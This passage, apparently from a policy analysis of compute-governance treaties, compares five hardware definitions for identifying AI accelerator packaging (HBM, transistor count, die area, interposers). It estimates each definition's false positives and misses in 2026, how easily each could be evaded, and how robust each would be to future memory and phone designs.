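Adding a 30-billion-transistor threshold to the HBM test probably doesn't change the result for any of these products. Used alone, the threshold would cover many consumer products. Apple's M3 Pro laptop chip, released in 2023, has 37 billion transistors. Nvidia's current RTX 5080 gaming card has 45.6 billion, and the cheaper RTX 5070 has 31.1 billion.

A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, fewer than the 92 billion in the M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023. Vera has 227 billion, more than the 208 billion Nvidia gives for its Blackwell GPUs, so a threshold high enough to exclude Vera would also exclude Blackwell.

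Transistor counts also rise with each new manufacturing process, whether or not the chip gets better at AI. The RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, has 28.3 billion transistors by Nvidia's count and would fall below the threshold. The newer RTX 5070 would exceed it, although it is slower at 16-bit AI arithmetic, with a peak of 123 trillion operations a second compared with 142 trillion for the RTX 3090, according to Nvidia.

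The definition must also count only logic transistors. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, Rubin's HBM contains another 2.5 trillion transistors, more than seven times as many as its logic. DRAM uses about one transistor per bit, so 4 GB contains more than 30 billion. A rule that counted every transistor in the package would therefore include any phone chip with 4 GB of memory attached, and the A20 Pro has 12 GB, according to the leak. If the rule also required HBM, the transistor threshold would be redundant, because the HBM alone would exceed it.

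A designer could also avoid declaring under the fourth definition by putting 29 billion logic transistors and one HBM4 stack in each package. Twelve of these packages would have 348 billion transistors and 24.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, slightly more than one Rubin on both measures. Links between packages are slower than links inside one, so the twelve would be worse at training large models. They could still be useful for running smaller models, which don't have to be split across many chips.

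### Why area sorts badly

The fifth definition doesn't depend on memory, and it catches two AI products that the HBM test misses, Cerebras's uncut wafer and Tesla's Dojo.

Its main weakness is that it misses accelerators with a single large die. The H100, which Scher and colleagues use as their yardstick, has a die of 814 mm², so a limit of 1,000 mm² would exclude it. Lowering the limit to 700 mm² would include the H100 but also the RTX 5090.

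A limit of 780 mm² would separate those two chips, but with a margin of only about 30 mm² on each side. Nvidia's largest gaming die grew from 608.5 mm² in the RTX 4090 to 750 mm² in the RTX 5090. An increase just a quarter as large would put the next card's die over the limit.

The fifth definition's other weakness is that it ignores the packaging method, so it would also catch server processors on ordinary organic substrates. These processors use many dies to fit more cores into one package, and together the dies can cover as much area as an accelerator's. One with twelve computing dies of 70 mm² and an input/output die of 400 mm² would total 1,240 mm². A treaty meant to identify advanced packaging plants would then include ordinary flip-chip plants.

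The definition also has to specify how to measure stacked dies. AMD places the MI455X's eight computing dies on top of two others, so measuring only the package's footprint would miss much of its silicon. Inspectors should add up the area of every logic die, including those underneath.

### False positives and misses in a year

Morgan Stanley forecasts that customers will need 1.384 million CoWoS wafers in 2026. About 195,000 of them might go to server processors, Nvidia's switches, Xilinx and Cisco rather than accelerators. If production falls 20 percent short of the remaining demand, about 950,000 wafers are left. At 9 to 16 packages per wafer, they would yield roughly 8 to 15 million accelerators. This estimate leaves out Chinese production and wrongly includes Broadcom's switch chips, so it is only good enough to compare definitions that differ by large factors.

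| Definition | False positives a year | Misses a year | Share of the catch that isn't AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced packaging | more than 1 billion | under 1 million | about 99 percent |
| 2. Interposer or bridge | about 60 million, or 175 million with the newest iPhones | under 1 million | 80 to 96 percent |
| 3. Logic and HBM | 0.2 to 0.8 million | under 1 million | 2 to 9 percent |
| 4. HBM and 30 billion | no more than definition 3 | under 1 million | no more than definition 3 |
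| 5. Logic above 1,000 mm² | 7 million or more | up to 3 million | at least a third |

The false positives come from these sources:

- For the first definition, the earlier estimates of 500 million fan-out packages and 500 million hybrid-bonded camera sensors in phones make up the billion. The total excludes flash memory, which would add hundreds of millions of dies.
- For the second, Intel's laptop processors supply about 50 million. Vera could add up to 5.75 million, Venice about 1.25 million, and Apple's M5 Pro and Max perhaps 5 million. The higher total assumes a full year of WMCM production at the rate investors expect for the end of 2026.
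- For the third, the estimate assumes that every Xilinx and Cisco package contains HBM, with 16 to 50 packages on each of their 15,000 wafers. Some of Broadcom's network chips may also have HBM, and nobody has published their number.
- For the fifth, the 7 million are Vera and Venice alone.

The first four definitions miss mainly accelerators without HBM, such as Groq's, which are still few. The fifth also misses single-die accelerators. The HBM that China imported in December 2024, enough for 1.75 million Ascend 910Bs, accounts for most of the 3 million. Building that many processors may take more than a year, so the true annual figure is probably lower.

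These figures exclude gaming cards that companies put in servers. By Nvidia's numbers, the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, or 42 percent of an H100's. All five definitions leave this card out, which is right for nearly all buyers except companies that fill racks with them.

The definitions would differ less in how many extra plants they cover than in how many extra products. Intel's laptop processors make up most of the second definition's false positives, but Intel would have to declare its EMIB-T production under an HBM test anyway. If it packages both at the same site, the laptop processors add no site to the list. The first definition would add sites unconnected to accelerators, including Sony's sensor plants and YMTC's flash factory.

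### If memory moves onto the processor

If a tenth of accelerators switched from HBM to DRAM bonded directly to the processor, with no interposer, the second, third and fourth definitions would miss another 0.8 to 1.5 million accelerators a year, at least doubling the number they miss. The first would still include them, because it covers all stacked dies. The fifth would include only those with more than 1,000 mm² of logic.

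TSMC might have enough bonding capacity for such a shift. Wallstreetcn reports talk of raising TSMC's planned 2027 SoIC capacity from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, with Nvidia taking much of it. At about 60 H100-sized processors per wafer, 50,000 wafers could carry 3 million processors a month. Heat and the supply of suitable DRAM are more likely to limit such designs.

The limit suggested earlier, 1,000 gigabytes a second for all DRAM in the package, would cover such processors, but it is probably too low because it could also cover Apple's M5 Ultra, a desktop chip. Apple advertises 1.2 terabytes a second for the M5 Ultra, 50 percent more than for the M3 Ultra. The limit would apply if the chip's memory is inside the package, as Apple said it was in the M3 family. Raising the limit to 2,000 gigabytes a second would exclude the M5 Ultra, but also Alibaba's research chip with stacked DRAM,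 which reached 1,380.

The American HBM rule's threshold of 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter of memory works better. A DRAM layer that covered an 800 mm² processor and delivered 2.5 terabytes a second would reach 3.1, well below HBM4's 20 but still above the threshold. The M5 Ultra would exceed the threshold only if all its memory fitted into less than 600 mm². The 512 GB version would then need to hold more than 85 GB in every 100 mm², while each of the MI455X's HBM4 stacks holds 36 GB in about the same area. The test would therefore almost certainly exclude at least the 512 GB version.

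### If phones and laptops adopt HBM

The third definition works best for the products of 2026, but it would work poorly if one phone in twenty had HBM. It would then include 50 million phones a year, at least three times the number of accelerators.

The 30-billion threshold would then be useful, though possibly not for long. Under the American counting method, a 98.6 mm² phone chip reaches 30 billion transistors at a process density of 304 million per square millimeter. Rubin, made on a 3 nm process, averages about 200 million per square millimeter, but a process's maximum density is higher than a real chip's average, and the A20 Pro already uses a 2 nm process. Many laptop chips would exceed the threshold from the start.

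| Definition | A tenth of accelerators use bonded DRAM | One phone in twenty has HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced packaging | no change | little change, because it already catches most phones |
| 2. Interposer or bridge | 0.8 to 1.5 million more misses | up to 50 million more false positives |
| 3. Logic and HBM | 0.8 to 1.5 million more misses | 50 million more false positives |
| 4. HBM and 30 billion | 0.8 to 1.5 million more misses | none until phone chips reach 30 billion |
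| 5. Logic above 1,000 mm² | more misses only among smaller processors | no change |

Counting HBM stacks might separate accelerators from consumer products for longer than counting transistors would. A phone would probably have room for only one stack, while the Ascend 910B has four and the MI455X has twelve. A rule covering only packages with at least two stacks would exclude one-stack phones without requiring a transistor estimate. It would also exempt the small one-stack packages described above, so negotiators would have to limit how many of them a plant could ship to data centers.
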